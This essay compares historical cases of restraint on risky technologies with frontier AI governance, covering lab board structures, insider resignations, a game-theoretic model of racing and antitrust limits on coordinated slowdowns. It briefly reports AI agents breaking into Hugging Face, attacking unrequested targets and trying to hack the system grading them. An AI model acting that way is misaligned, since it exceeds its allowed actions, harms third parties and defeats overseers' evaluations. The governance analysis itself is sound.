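Doctors suspected cigarettes long before anyone restricted them. Isaac Adler suggested a link with lung cancer in 1912, and Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill published strong evidence in 1950, according to *Maintaining momentum*. In 1954 the heads of the biggest US tobacco companies set up a joint research committee. Its purpose, according to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*, was to fund science that would sustain doubt about the harms of smoking. The Surgeon General's report of 1964 drew wide attention, and Congress required warning labels the next year. The companies did not reach their large settlement with 46 states until 1998. It released millions of internal documents, and Smith and McDaniel (2016) say in *The Policy Dystopia Model* that these exposed much of what the industry had done.

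The tobacco industry also used voluntary agreements as a tactic. A 1989 planning document written for a major British company shows that the industry knew these agreements did not work and promoted them to avoid mandatory rules, according to *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress*. This is a reason to be wary of safety frameworks that an AI developer can rewrite. It does not prove that AI developers are acting in bad faith, and some have asked for binding laws, which the tobacco companies were trying to avoid.

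The delay has been even longer for greenhouse gases. Svante Arrhenius calculated in 1896 that carbon dioxide could warm the planet. Climate change became prominent in American politics in 1988, and governments signed a framework convention in 1992. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding targets for industrial countries only, and the United States never ratified it. Maxwell and Briscoe warned that year against treating the Montreal Protocol on ozone as a model for climate policy. A few producers gained from the ozone treaty, and millions of users each paid a little. Cutting carbon emissions would impose concentrated costs on powerful industries, while the benefits would be spread across the world.

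### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

Koomey and Hultman (2011) think that the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979 did less to stop nuclear power in the United States than other causes combined, although the accident is often given as the reason. In *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause*, they compared the dates of construction permits, completions and cancellations. About 40% of cancellations came before 1979, and utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973. Growth in electricity demand had fallen from about 7% a year to 3%, and interest rates rose to around 20%. New safety rules after the accident also raised costs and delayed some plants.

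In *The effect of TMI on the electric grid*, Poberejsky argues instead that the Three Mile Island accident halted the growth of the reactor fleet. He estimates that replacing fossil fuels with nuclear power could have avoided 2.3 million premature deaths, but that would have required utilities to build reactors they had begun cancelling before the accident. Nuclear power might still have recovered in the 1980s without the accident, and Poberejsky is right that restraint can do harm when the substitute is coal. The more useful lesson for AI is that people may credit a frightening event with a slowdown that investors had already begun.

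### What separates fast restraint from slow

| Technology | First evidence | Public alarm | Binding rule | Producers | Who bore the cost | Substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atmospheric nuclear tests | 1954 | 1954–59 | 1963 treaty | Three signatories; France and China outside | Weapons programmes | Underground tests |
| CFCs | 1974 | 1975; again 1985–86 | 1987 protocol | Fewer than six large ones | Users, a little each | Known by 1980, but dearer |
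| Recombinant DNA | 1973, conjecture only | 1974–77 | 1976 guidelines, through funding | Many laboratories, one main funder | Researchers, through delay | Safer strains and laboratories |
| Tobacco | 1912 suspicion; 1950 strong evidence | 1964 | 1965 labels; 1998 settlement | A few large companies | Companies and smokers | None most smokers wanted |
| Greenhouse gases | 1896 theory | 1988 | 1997, some countries only | Very many emitters | Fuel producers and energy users | Expensive for decades |
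| US nuclear power | 1975 reactor fire | 1979 | Stricter safety rules from 1979 | Few reactor makers, many utilities | Utilities and customers | Mainly coal |

Restraints that take about as long to arrive can differ greatly in strength. Congress required cigarette warning labels 15 years after strong evidence of harm appeared in 1950, and the Montreal Protocol came 13 years after the ozone hypothesis. But the labels only disclosed the risk, which is the weakest form of restraint, while the Protocol cut CFC production in half.

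Having few producers made it easier to restrict CFCs, but it cannot be enough, because a few companies also dominated the American cigarette market and their small number helped them organise a common defence. The companies that made and used CFCs split, first when consumer brands abandoned the chemicals and then when DuPont moved ahead of its European rivals. Maxwell and Briscoe call the resulting alliance a coalition of "the green and the greedy". Such a split seems to matter more than the number of firms.

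Visible harm also helped bring about restraint, particularly when people could connect it to a cause. Nuclear fallout in milk and the hole in the ozone layer frightened people who didn't read technical reports. By contrast, a smoker's cancer appeared decades after the first cigarette, and nobody could prove which cigarette or company had caused it. Rules were also easier to agree on when others could check compliance, as with nuclear tests in the atmosphere.

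Substitutes may have mattered most. In each of the three faster cases, people gave up a harmful by-product or a careless method but kept nearly everything they valued. Households kept their refrigerators, biologists kept cloning genes and the superpowers kept improving their bombs. None of these cases shows powerful actors giving up a capability they badly wanted, so they support the expectation about AI less than they first appear to.

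In most of the slow cases, the third premise failed because those who wanted restraint could not prevail. Many officials knew by 1964 that smoking killed, and governments accepted in 1992 that warming was a problem. Climate policy then also failed on the fourth premise, because its first binding targets left out many of the largest emitters.

### How frontier AI scores

Only a handful of companies can afford to train a frontier AI model, which should make restraint easier. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) suggests that AI involves more diverse actors than climate change does. That may be true of AI in general, but it seems unlikely to be true of frontier AI.

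Frontier AI has weaker substitutes than CFCs did. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes a regime in which people could keep using existing systems while governments restricted the training of more dangerous ones. Last year's model would be an adequate replacement for next year's for many customers, but not for a company that has borrowed heavily to build the next one, or for a government that expects a rival to have it. DuPont's substitutes for CFCs had been known for years before regulation made them worth selling. Safer kinds of AI could conceivably emerge in the same way once rules created a market for them, though nobody has yet shown that they would be as capable.

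Harm from AI is often attributable, because developers keep records of what their models did, but it has not been very visible. The misbehaviour that companies reported in 2026 did little damage, and the most serious dangers are still to come. AI therefore gets a middling score here, but one serious accident could raise it.

AI industry leaders disagree in public about slowing down. Altman and Amodei say they support a slower pace, while Zuckerberg says he opposes a coordinated slowdown. David Sacks suspects Anthropic of wanting regulation for its own advantage, much as European chemical companies suspected that DuPont wanted an ozone treaty because it had made a technical breakthrough. The ozone case suggests that an alliance can work even if a member has selfish motives. But DuPont had a more profitable product to sell after the ban, and an AI developer that agrees to slow down has no comparable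 advantage unless the rules hurt its rivals more.

AI again falls in the middle on how easily outsiders can check compliance. *The Closing Window* proposes compute thresholds, monitored data centres and tracked chips, all of which concern large physical things. Research into better algorithms is much harder to detect. A limit on training compute could therefore work like the 1963 treaty, stopping the activity outsiders can detect while progress continues by other means.

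Frontier AI differs from both groups in two ways. First, the capability that makes it dangerous is often the one that makes it useful, as with finding flaws in software, so the danger is not a by-product that a rule could simply remove. In this respect it is closer to nuclear weapons than to nuclear tests. Second, its makers warn of the danger, as Berg's colleagues did, but they have fortunes at stake, as the tobacco companies did, and most do not depend on government grants that an agency could withhold.

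### How much six cases can prove

Historians and advocates remember the Montreal Protocol because it worked and tobacco because the deceit was scandalous. They pay less attention to cases that ended in dull compromise, and dangers that nobody noticed leave no history. Hammitt, Wiener and colleagues (2005) warn in *Precautionary Regulation in Europe and the United States* that choosing cases by prominence is "an invitation to bias and error". To avoid this, they compiled 2,878 distinct risks, drew 100 at random and compared how strictly Europe and the United States had regulated each. They found no information on regulation in either place for 12 of the 100, possibly because neither had regulated them.

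Their study still cannot provide the missing figure, because they did not record when evidence of each risk first emerged. A random sample with those dates would test the expectation far better than six famous cases. With five explanatory features and only six cases, a pattern could easily fit by luck. Tobacco alone refutes the strong claim that widely recognised danger always brings effective restraint, but the six cases are weak evidence of how often it does.

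A different objection is that none of these technologies is similar enough to AI to be informative. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) observes that there is little record of regulating technologies able to raise economic output tenfold, because few if any have existed. AI also changes much faster. DuPont defended its early wait for research by arguing that ozone loss would be gradual. The Montreal treaty came thirteen years after the ozone hypothesis. The transformer, the neural-network design behind today's frontier models, dates from 2017 and has existed for less time than that. If AI policy took as long, it would probably arrive too late to affect the systems that prompted it.

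AI's greater economic value and faster progress make forecasts from earlier technologies less reliable. They also make restraint harder, because more people have a reason to resist it and there is less time to overcome their resistance. Governments can sometimes act quickly, as the order against Fable 5 showed, but an emergency order against one company is much easier to issue than a treaty.

Unlike refrigerants or cigarettes, AI could also take part in the debate over its own regulation. The tobacco industry had to pay scientists and publicists to spread doubt. The European Environment Agency notes in a chapter on second-hand smoke research that sponsoring and criticising studies is expensive, so corporations can be expected to do more of it than public-health groups. Cheap AI might narrow that gap by helping small groups analyse documents and answer misleading claims. But developers decide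 how their models respond to questions about AI, and a company that wanted to play down the danger could do so in millions of private conversations, where outsiders would struggle to notice.

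## The power of safety-minded people inside AI companies

If an AI company played down the danger, its own employees would be among the first to know. They see test results before anyone else, and some of them help decide when a model is ready for release. Many took the job because they worry about AI. But this gives them power only if they can change what the company does against its leaders' wishes.

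### Where inside power comes from

The most obvious source of employees' power is their scarce skill. Few people know how to train a frontier model, and rivals are eager to hire them. A company can usually lose one of them without serious harm, but not many at once. Staff therefore have this power when they act together, and they may use it for something other than safety.

A few people also hold formal authority, such as whoever approves each release and the board of directors, which can dismiss the chief executive. Written commitments help employees who lack that authority. A researcher who wants more testing can point to the company's safety framework instead of relying on her own opinion, although the company can later rewrite the framework.

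Finally, insiders know things the public does not, such as how a model behaved in a test the company never published. A warning from them is more credible than the same warning from an outsider. But their employer's confidentiality rules limit what they may say, and an insider who breaks those rules can lose their job and their access to such information.

### Exit, voice and loyalty

*Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), by the economist Albert Hirschman, gives the standard account of what people do when an organisation they belong to gets worse. They can leave, which he called exit, or stay and try to change it, which he called voice. Loyalty makes them slower to leave and more inclined to speak up first. Voice is more effective when leaders believe the critic might leave. But if leaving is too easy, the people who care most go first, and the organisation loses its best critics.

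Leaving, or threatening to, gives employees of an AI company leverage when many do it together, when the company cannot replace them, or when they have something to tell the public. One person leaving quietly may only make life easier for management. Speaking up works best when the listener has authority and the request is easy to grant. Loyalty can help, because a warning from someone known to be committed to the company is hard to dismiss, but someone who will never leave cannot credibly threaten to.

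Hirschman also noticed that nobody can fully leave an organisation whose harm reaches everyone. A researcher who resigns from an AI company still has to live with whatever it builds, which is a good reason to stay and try to prevent the worst. But Hirschman warned that this reason can seem stronger as the organisation gets worse, so a person never finds the right moment to leave. He was thinking partly of American officials who privately opposed the Vietnam War but stayed in their jobs.

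### OpenAI's board in November 2023

OpenAI's directors once had about as much formal power as a safety-minded insider could want. Their nonprofit board controlled the company and had a duty to its mission of benefiting humanity, with no obligation to maximise profit. On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. The four were the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and three outsiders, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner.

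Altman returned within four days. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) attributes his return to an employee revolt and investor pressure, and notes that most of the directors who had removed him then left the board. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor and its supplier of computing power, had offered to hire Altman and any staff who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees, including Sutskever, who had changed his mind, signed a letter threatening to leave. Many of them also expected to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion, which the crisis put in doubt.

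The directors had the legal right to dismiss Altman, and no court forced them to reverse the decision. They gave in because they would otherwise have governed a company with almost no staff. Quitting usually weakens a group of employees by scattering them, but Microsoft's offer to hire them would have kept this group together. The board also had few allies, partly because it never gave employees a detailed explanation.

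The evidence only partly supports the common view that Altman's dismissal was a failed attempt to restrain AI. WilmerHale, the law firm that later reviewed the dismissal, blamed a breakdown in trust and found that concerns about product safety or the pace of development had not caused it. Toner has since said that Altman gave the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, and Stokel-Walker considers the exact dynamics still contested. Employees might have reacted differently if the directors had shown them evidence of a dangerous model. But in this case, the scarce skills that are supposed to give safety-minded staff their power gave employees leverage against the board, which had the most authority to restrain the company.

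### The conditions on OpenAI's restructuring

Two state officials later rebuilt part of that authority. In October 2025 the attorneys general of Delaware, OpenAI's legal home, and California, where it has its headquarters, allowed it to turn its business into a public benefit corporation. This is a for-profit company whose directors must balance the shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose. In exchange, OpenAI accepted several conditions:

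- The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, keeps the power to appoint and remove the company's directors.
- On matters of safety and security, the directors must consider only the mission and may not consider the shareholders' financial interests.
- The nonprofit's safety and security committee can order precautions, including a halt to a release, even if the company's own risk thresholds would permit it.
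- The committee's chair may observe the company's board meetings but may not be a member of that board.
- The company must notify Delaware's attorney general before making significant changes to its governance.

The committee can halt a release, which is the third step on the ladder of restraint, and management cannot remove that power by editing a policy document. State officials can enforce the agreement, which is support the 2023 board could not count on. However, the committee learns about models mainly from the company it oversees, and at the time of the restructuring nearly everyone on the nonprofit's board also sat on the company's board. If the committee stopped an important model, it could face the same kind of revolt as the 2023 board.

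The agreement may not last, either. If the structure prevented OpenAI from going public at a reasonable valuation, a critic quoted by Fortune (2026) would not be surprised if the company asked the attorneys general to modify the agreement. OpenAI has since decided not to list in 2026 while it continues its safety work, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), so the prediction remains untested.

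### Anthropic's trust and its stock-market listing

Anthropic's safeguard is its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and hold a special class of stock that lets them elect directors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes the original plan, under which the trustees would elect one of five directors at first and eventually three. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, which gives it legal room to put safety ahead of profit without losing a lawsuit to investors.

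Directors chosen by the trust became a majority of the board in April 2026, when it appointed Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis. By early October one of the trust's four seats was vacant, which left three directors chosen by the trust and three others, including the chief executive, Dario Amodei. The trust's directors could not outvote the others until the trustees filled the seat, and *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) points out that the chief executive could break ties.

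The listing on 19 November 2026 changed who elects the directors whom the trust does not. Before it, ordinary shareholders elected two directors and a class of investors elected another. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) sets out an arrangement in which a single share, owned jointly by the seven co-founders, elects all of these directors and carries 50.1% of the vote on general matters. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains that selling more stock cannot dilute the share's voting power. If most of the founders can't agree on how to vote, the share follows the public's votes. It expires once the number of remaining founders has been below three for 90 days.

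Public investors therefore gained almost no formal control, and earlier investors lost a guaranteed seat. This should reassure anyone who feared that Wall Street would force Anthropic to abandon safety. The founders benefit most, because they gained power relative to both the trust and investors.

The trust needs all four of its seats for a majority on the seven-member board. TechCrunch, as relayed by the Chinese news site ifeng, reported that for one of those seats, a board committee can refuse the trust's choice of director, or its removal of the director without cause, and send the matter to a vote of employees. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees agree with them. Anthropic's staff might be able to do this by voting, without having to threaten to resign as OpenAI's staff did to defeat their board. This could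 protect the company from a reckless trust, but trustees who wanted a costly slowdown would need support from employees, who own stock in the company.

Stockholders may also be able to override the trust. Its designers said in 2023 that a large enough majority of stockholders could amend it. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an essay from before the listing, argued that Anthropic had never publicly shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. According to loops, the company's charter contains no stockholder override, and loops infers that it must be in the trust's own agreement, which was not public in early October. The founders' new block of votes might make it harder for investors alone to remove the trust, depending on how the agreement counts votes.

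Even a secure trust would act indirectly. The prospectus gives the trustees no authority over daily management or strategy (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, describes a trustee power to block important decisions, but the terms are undisclosed. Trustees who objected to a release would mostly have to work through directors, who could overrule or dismiss the chief executive.

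The four trustees at the time of the filing were a global-health executive, a national-security specialist, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. All are experienced, but none made a career in AI safety, and Mowshowitz thinks they look more like a good governance body than a safety one. In *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, Kahn (2026) expected the listing to put growing pressure on the structure. Shareholders can't outvote the founders, but they can sell their shares, and a falling price would hurt every employee who holds stock.

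### What became of the promise to pause

Anthropic dropped the promise to pause from its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, two months before directors chosen by the trust became a majority of the board. Earlier versions of the policy had required the board to consult the trust before changing it, but this was not enough to keep the promise in place.

The new version separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Time magazine reported that Anthropic still promises to delay development if its leaders believe both that it is ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. This promise could matter a good deal if Anthropic were clearly ahead. But its leaders decide whether both conditions hold, and a company in a close race could nearly always conclude that it is not ahead.

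OpenAI had already included a similar exception in its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, which allowed it to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

As danger approaches, better evidence and higher stakes give AI companies more reason to strengthen their safety commitments, but the companies also have to give up more to keep them. A company gives up nothing when it promises to pause at a distant threshold. When it reaches the threshold, it has customers, investors and rivals, and the promise now applies to the product it is about to sell. By October 2026, Anthropic had about $800 billion in computing commitments, by Mowshowitz's count. He also reads the company's prospectus as making automated AI research the core of the business and warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it does not succeed.

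Some promises became firmer in 2026, mostly those that required the companies to give up less. Anthropic cut its evaluations off from the live internet, and both Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give outside evaluators employee-like access. Mowshowitz found that Anthropic was willing to grant this access on its own, but would limit the pace of development only if the whole industry did.

Anthropic may well be right that its rivals would not have paused with it. But a commitment that weakens under competitive pressure is least useful to employees when the company is racing its rivals, which is when they would most want to invoke it.

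*The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a 2026 Substack essay, concludes that none of the company's scaling policy, customers, computing partners, public shareholders or trust can now impose a "governed pause". Such a pause takes effect before release, applies to building the next model and follows a rule the company accepted in advance. The conclusion seems right for the policy, which management can revise. It is slightly too strong for the trust, which could in principle choose directors willing to pause, though nobody has seen it try.

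### One resignation and three dismissals

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, announced on X that he was resigning from Anthropic. He accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives. MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) reports that he was worried about unsafe practices and people underestimating what AI could do. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". He had given up his equity in Anthropic, which made it hard to accuse him of speaking for gain.

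Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science work, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). Although Coxon had quit and Hubinger still worked there, they told the public much the same thing. Hubinger's agreement probably made Coxon's warning harder to dismiss as a disgruntled former employee's complaint.

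Within about a week, Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI had all called for AI development to slow down, and Amodei had published his plan for pacing the frontier. ABC News reported that this consensus came after the resignation, and noted that the leading companies could in theory have slowed down at any time. The three men made their proposals conditional on cooperation and, to some extent, on government regulation.

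It is hard to say how much Coxon caused. OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face that summer, and the evaluation group METR had published a detailed report on the incident in late August. A long essay with a worked-out plan probably took more than a few days to write. The resignation may have been a focusing event for leaders already inclined to speak, as Kingdon's account of policy windows would suggest. It drew attention and perhaps affected when they spoke, but it did not force any company to train a model more slowly.

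OpenAI's dispute with its own researchers began a few weeks later. On 1 October the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had parted with three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, over confidential information allegedly shared with an outside safety group. In its first statements, collected in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026), OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information outside its procedures. On 9 October, it called this a "breach of trust" and denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out.

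*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) also reports the researchers' account, which differs from the company's. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and he considered talking to it part of his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems possible to monitor. According to the researchers' letter, he removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes OpenAI dismissed the researchers for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

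OpenAI has not said what information the three shared, so an outsider can't tell whose account is better. The three could have broken a legitimate rule while trying to do something valuable. Companies have secrets worth protecting, including some that would help an attacker, and a firm that lets outside evaluators in will need to control what information leaves.

The effect on other employees may not depend on who is right. The researchers' letter warned that the way OpenAI had communicated about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement over safety. An OpenAI employee who is unsure what is allowed now has a strong reason to say less to an evaluator. Leaving also gives employees much less influence when the employer chooses the timing. Coxon left with a prepared message and his reputation intact, while the three researchers had to answer an accusation before the public would listen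 to their concerns.

### Whether to stay

In "Ten people on the inside" (2025), Buck Shlegeris of the research group Redwood Research imagined a company that mostly ignores the danger but employs about ten people who take it seriously. They have little political power, so they can only win precautions that use few resources and do not annoy their colleagues much. They could still, for instance, monitor how the company uses its own models or catch a system trying to deceive its makers. If they all resigned on principle, nobody would do this work.

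Anthropic's 2026 review of its own test records, which no regulator had ordered, supports part of this argument. But Anthropic's leaders were far more willing than those in Shlegeris's example, so the review is better evidence that insiders notice problems than that they can overcome resistance.

The argument for leaving is that worried employees make a company look more careful than it is. Their presence reassures recruits, journalists and legislators, and management can listen politely without changing its plans. James Thomson, a former official whom Hirschman cites, saw this happen in the US government during the Vietnam War. Officials with doubts became the accepted doubters, and their colleagues felt they had heard the other side.

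The clearest example of an expensive safety promise that failed is OpenAI's 2023 pledge to give its superalignment team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, resigned in May 2024, complaining that it had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike joined Anthropic, so OpenAI lost a skilled critic to a competitor but continued the work he had criticised.

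The two arguments mostly concern requests of different sizes, so they conflict less than they seem to. Insiders have had some success in getting tests, monitoring and disconnected servers, but have done badly when they wanted a large share of the computing power or a binding promise to stop. This comparison is somewhat unfair to those who stayed, because quiet successes, such as talking a manager out of a dangerous release, are less likely to make the news than angry departures. But if many of these successes had delayed a major model against the leaders' wishes, at least a few would probably have become public by now.

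Whether to stay or leave also depends on the person's role. An engineer who speeds up training and could be replaced within weeks may do more good by leaving, especially if she can explain why. Leaving is riskier for safety when the person runs tests on which a release depends, because a less careful successor might not report a bad result. Both need to decide in advance what would make them resign. Otherwise they risk falling into the trap Hirschman described, treating each new danger as another reason to stay.

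## Whether competing companies can slow down together

A company whose employees persuade it to slow down may lose its lead to a less careful rival. *Pacing the Frontier*, signed in July 2026, says every AI company is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two people each make the choice that is best for themselves and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. The comparison fits while companies think the danger is small. As the danger grows, they face a different problem, which is easier to solve but won't resolve itself.

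### A race between two companies

Suppose two companies each choose whether to race or slow down. If they make the same choice, they split a market worth 10, so each gets 5. If only one races, it wins the whole market. Racing may also cause a disaster that lowers each company's payoff by 100, even if only one raced. The probability of disaster is q1 if one company races, q2 if both do, and zero if neither does. A company's expected payoff is the value of its market share minus 100 times the probability of disaster.

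| What the companies do | Payoffs when q1 = 3% and q2 = 5% | Payoffs when q1 = 8% and q2 = 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Both slow down | 5 each | 5 each |
| One races, the other slows down | 7 for the racer, −3 for the other | 2 for the racer, −8 for the other |
| Both race | 0 each | −5 each |

At the lower risk, a company that expects its rival to slow down gets 7 by racing and 5 by slowing down. If it expects its rival to race, it gets 0 by racing and −3 by slowing down. Racing is better either way, so both companies race and get 0, although each would get 5 if both slowed down. A promise to slow down is unlikely to change this unless someone can enforce it, because each company would gain by breaking its promise even if it were sure the other would keep theirs.

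At the higher risk, a company that expects its rival to slow down gets 5 by doing the same and only 2 by racing, so it no longer wants to cheat. But if it expects its rival to race, it still prefers racing (−5) to slowing down alone (−8). Game theorists call this an assurance problem. Both companies would prefer to slow down together, but they could keep racing because neither trusts the other to slow down.

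The difference comes from how much risk a company can remove by itself. If its rival has slowed down, a company that also slows gives up 5 in sales and removes all the risk, which is worthwhile once q1 is above 5%. If its rival is racing, it gives up the same 5 but removes only the gap between q2 and q1, which is two percentage points in both columns. Slowing down alone would make sense only if that gap were more than five points. Even if the chance of disaster were 50% with one company racing and 52% with two, a company whose rival was set on racing would do slightly better by racing too, at −47 instead of −50.

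As the danger grows, companies need less trust in each other to slow down. At 8% and 10%, a company should slow down if it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to do so too. At 13% and 15%, a likelihood above about 27% is enough. Outsiders who can confirm what each company is doing may therefore determine whether companies race or slow down, even without the power to punish. Fortune (2026) similarly described the aim of the July statement as verifying a slowdown and holding every company to the same rules at the same time.

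The companies also have to have similar beliefs about the danger. If one believes the lower figures and the other the higher ones, the first will race regardless, and the second will race because it knows this. Mark Zuckerberg has a more optimistic view of AI's future than the companies that want a coordinated slowdown, according to ABC News, and this makes his opposition to one a problem for them.

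A real race is less stark than this example. A company that waits six weeks does not lose all its customers, and companies make the choice many times, so each can respond to a rival's cheating by speeding up again. That threat would no longer deter cheating if AI became so good at building AI that a short lead became permanent. There are also more than two companies, and one holdout might be enough to restart the race.

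### Nine hours in September

Anthropic had raised the idea of a joint slowdown in June 2026 because it was concerned about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build their own successors. *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the company wanted all AI labs, including itself, to prepare to slow down together if this began. Anthropic thought at the time that it had not yet begun.

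On 12 September, four days after Jacob Coxon resigned, Dario Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier", which gave two reasons why he thought investment in safety was no longer enough. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second was the behaviour of OpenAI's agents in July, which alarmed him. They had attacked targets that nobody asked them to attack, sacrificed themselves for the group's success and tried to hack the system that graded them. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm of such agents could take over the whole internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

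Amodei also explained why he now supported a slowdown, an idea he had thought senseless when campaigners first called for a pause in 2023. He thought researchers could have done little with extra time then, because the models could not yet deceive people or act coherently in the world. He compared studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He argued that researchers can learn much more from current models about what can go wrong, so an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. This reasonably answers the objection that a slowdown only postpones the danger, though it depends on companies using the time for safety research.

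Amodei's plan began with outside evaluators, whom Anthropic agreed to admit immediately. The next steps were shared standards and limits among companies in democratic countries, then agreements with authoritarian states. He stressed that pacing did not mean halting training, and that progress would still seem fast.

Within nine hours, leaders of the other three big American labs had endorsed the idea. Berkowitz gives the sequence:

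- Elon Musk of SpaceXAI, who had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown, wrote "Dario is right" about an hour after the essay appeared.
- Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed at 12.30 p.m. that "we need to pace the frontier".
- Demis Hassabis, the co-founder and chair of Google DeepMind, wrote at 7 p.m. that the direction was correct but the details needed working through.

Only Altman added a specific commitment, to give outside evaluators the same access. He also postponed OpenAI's stock-market listing. A few days earlier, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, had written that the company would support international ways of deciding when development should slow or stop. Altman wrote on X that safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough) and monitoring "have significant costs", but he thought they were well worth it.

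These statements changed what each company could expect of the others, which is useful in an assurance problem. But they didn't specify how much any company would slow down, for how long or compared with what. Companies that have agreed only to slow down can't tell whether one of them has broken the agreement.

### Washington's response

Amodei's plan required government help, but the first response was discouraging. On 13 September President Trump told reporters that the warnings were exaggerated and that "negative forces" were behind them. He said guardrails were possible, but he wanted to keep America's lead over China because "whoever wins AI, wins". NPR's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026) also reports that the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, opposed a moratorium and wanted technology companies to lead in making AI safer.

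Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*, describes Amodei's request as one for an antitrust waiver, so that competitors could coordinate on safety. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, in effect turned this down and told the companies to slow down by themselves. He said he supported their decision to be responsible if their unreleased models were frightening enough, but told them to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". He added that if they did not slow down voluntarily, everyone would know that their call for a slowdown had been a bid for regulatory capture or an election-season "psyop".

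Sacks was right that any company may slow down without permission. But in the game above, a company that slows down while its rival races gets the worst result, and Sacks did not offer to help the companies agree to slow down together.

Customers soon gave the companies another reason to be cautious. On 18 September, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in northern California. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that the plaintiffs accuse the companies of illegally agreeing to slow down, mostly on the day of Amodei's essay. They say the deal would make subscriptions less valuable, and they want to represent every paying subscriber in the country. They also cite the statement that employees signed in July as evidence of coordination.

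The plaintiffs say they also want AI to be safe. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, warned that AI "could kill us all" if profit-seeking companies decide by private agreement how safe it should be. The plaintiffs do not object if a company decides on its own to slow down, or if the companies ask Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

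### What competitors may lawfully agree on

The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade. American courts judge most agreements by the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against any benefits to it. They treat a few kinds as illegal per se, whatever the companies' reasons. These include agreements between competitors to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output.

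Several forms of cooperation on safety carry fairly little risk under these rules. Companies may lobby together for a law, even one that would restrict competition, because the courts protect the right to petition the government. They may usually publish safety research and help write common tests. A company may also slow down publicly and hope others follow, as long as it has not made a deal with them.

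An agreement to train models more slowly is legally riskier, because it looks like a limit on output. Courts might hesitate to call it illegal per se, since they have little experience of such agreements. But even under the rule of reason, the Sherman Act does not let companies justify an agreement by arguing that competition is itself harmful, and the AI companies would have to argue something quite close to that. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected this defence from a professional body that had forbidden its members to compete on price, arguing that cheap bids would lead to unsafe buildings.

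This strictness makes sense because a court can't easily tell whether competitors who agree to slow down want to protect the public or to avoid the expense of improving their products. In 1969, for example, the US Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of conspiring to delay the development of pollution controls. The companies settled without admitting guilt.

*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) had warned in June that antitrust law might prevent the coordinated, verified pause that Anthropic was considering. But to win the lawsuit, the plaintiffs need to show that the companies made an agreement, and it is not obvious that three executives made one by praising an essay in public. The plaintiffs may also struggle to prove that subscribers lost anything, since the companies kept releasing better models. Even if the suit fails, it could discourage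 cooperation, because private plaintiffs in antitrust cases can claim three times their losses and every meeting between the companies could become evidence.

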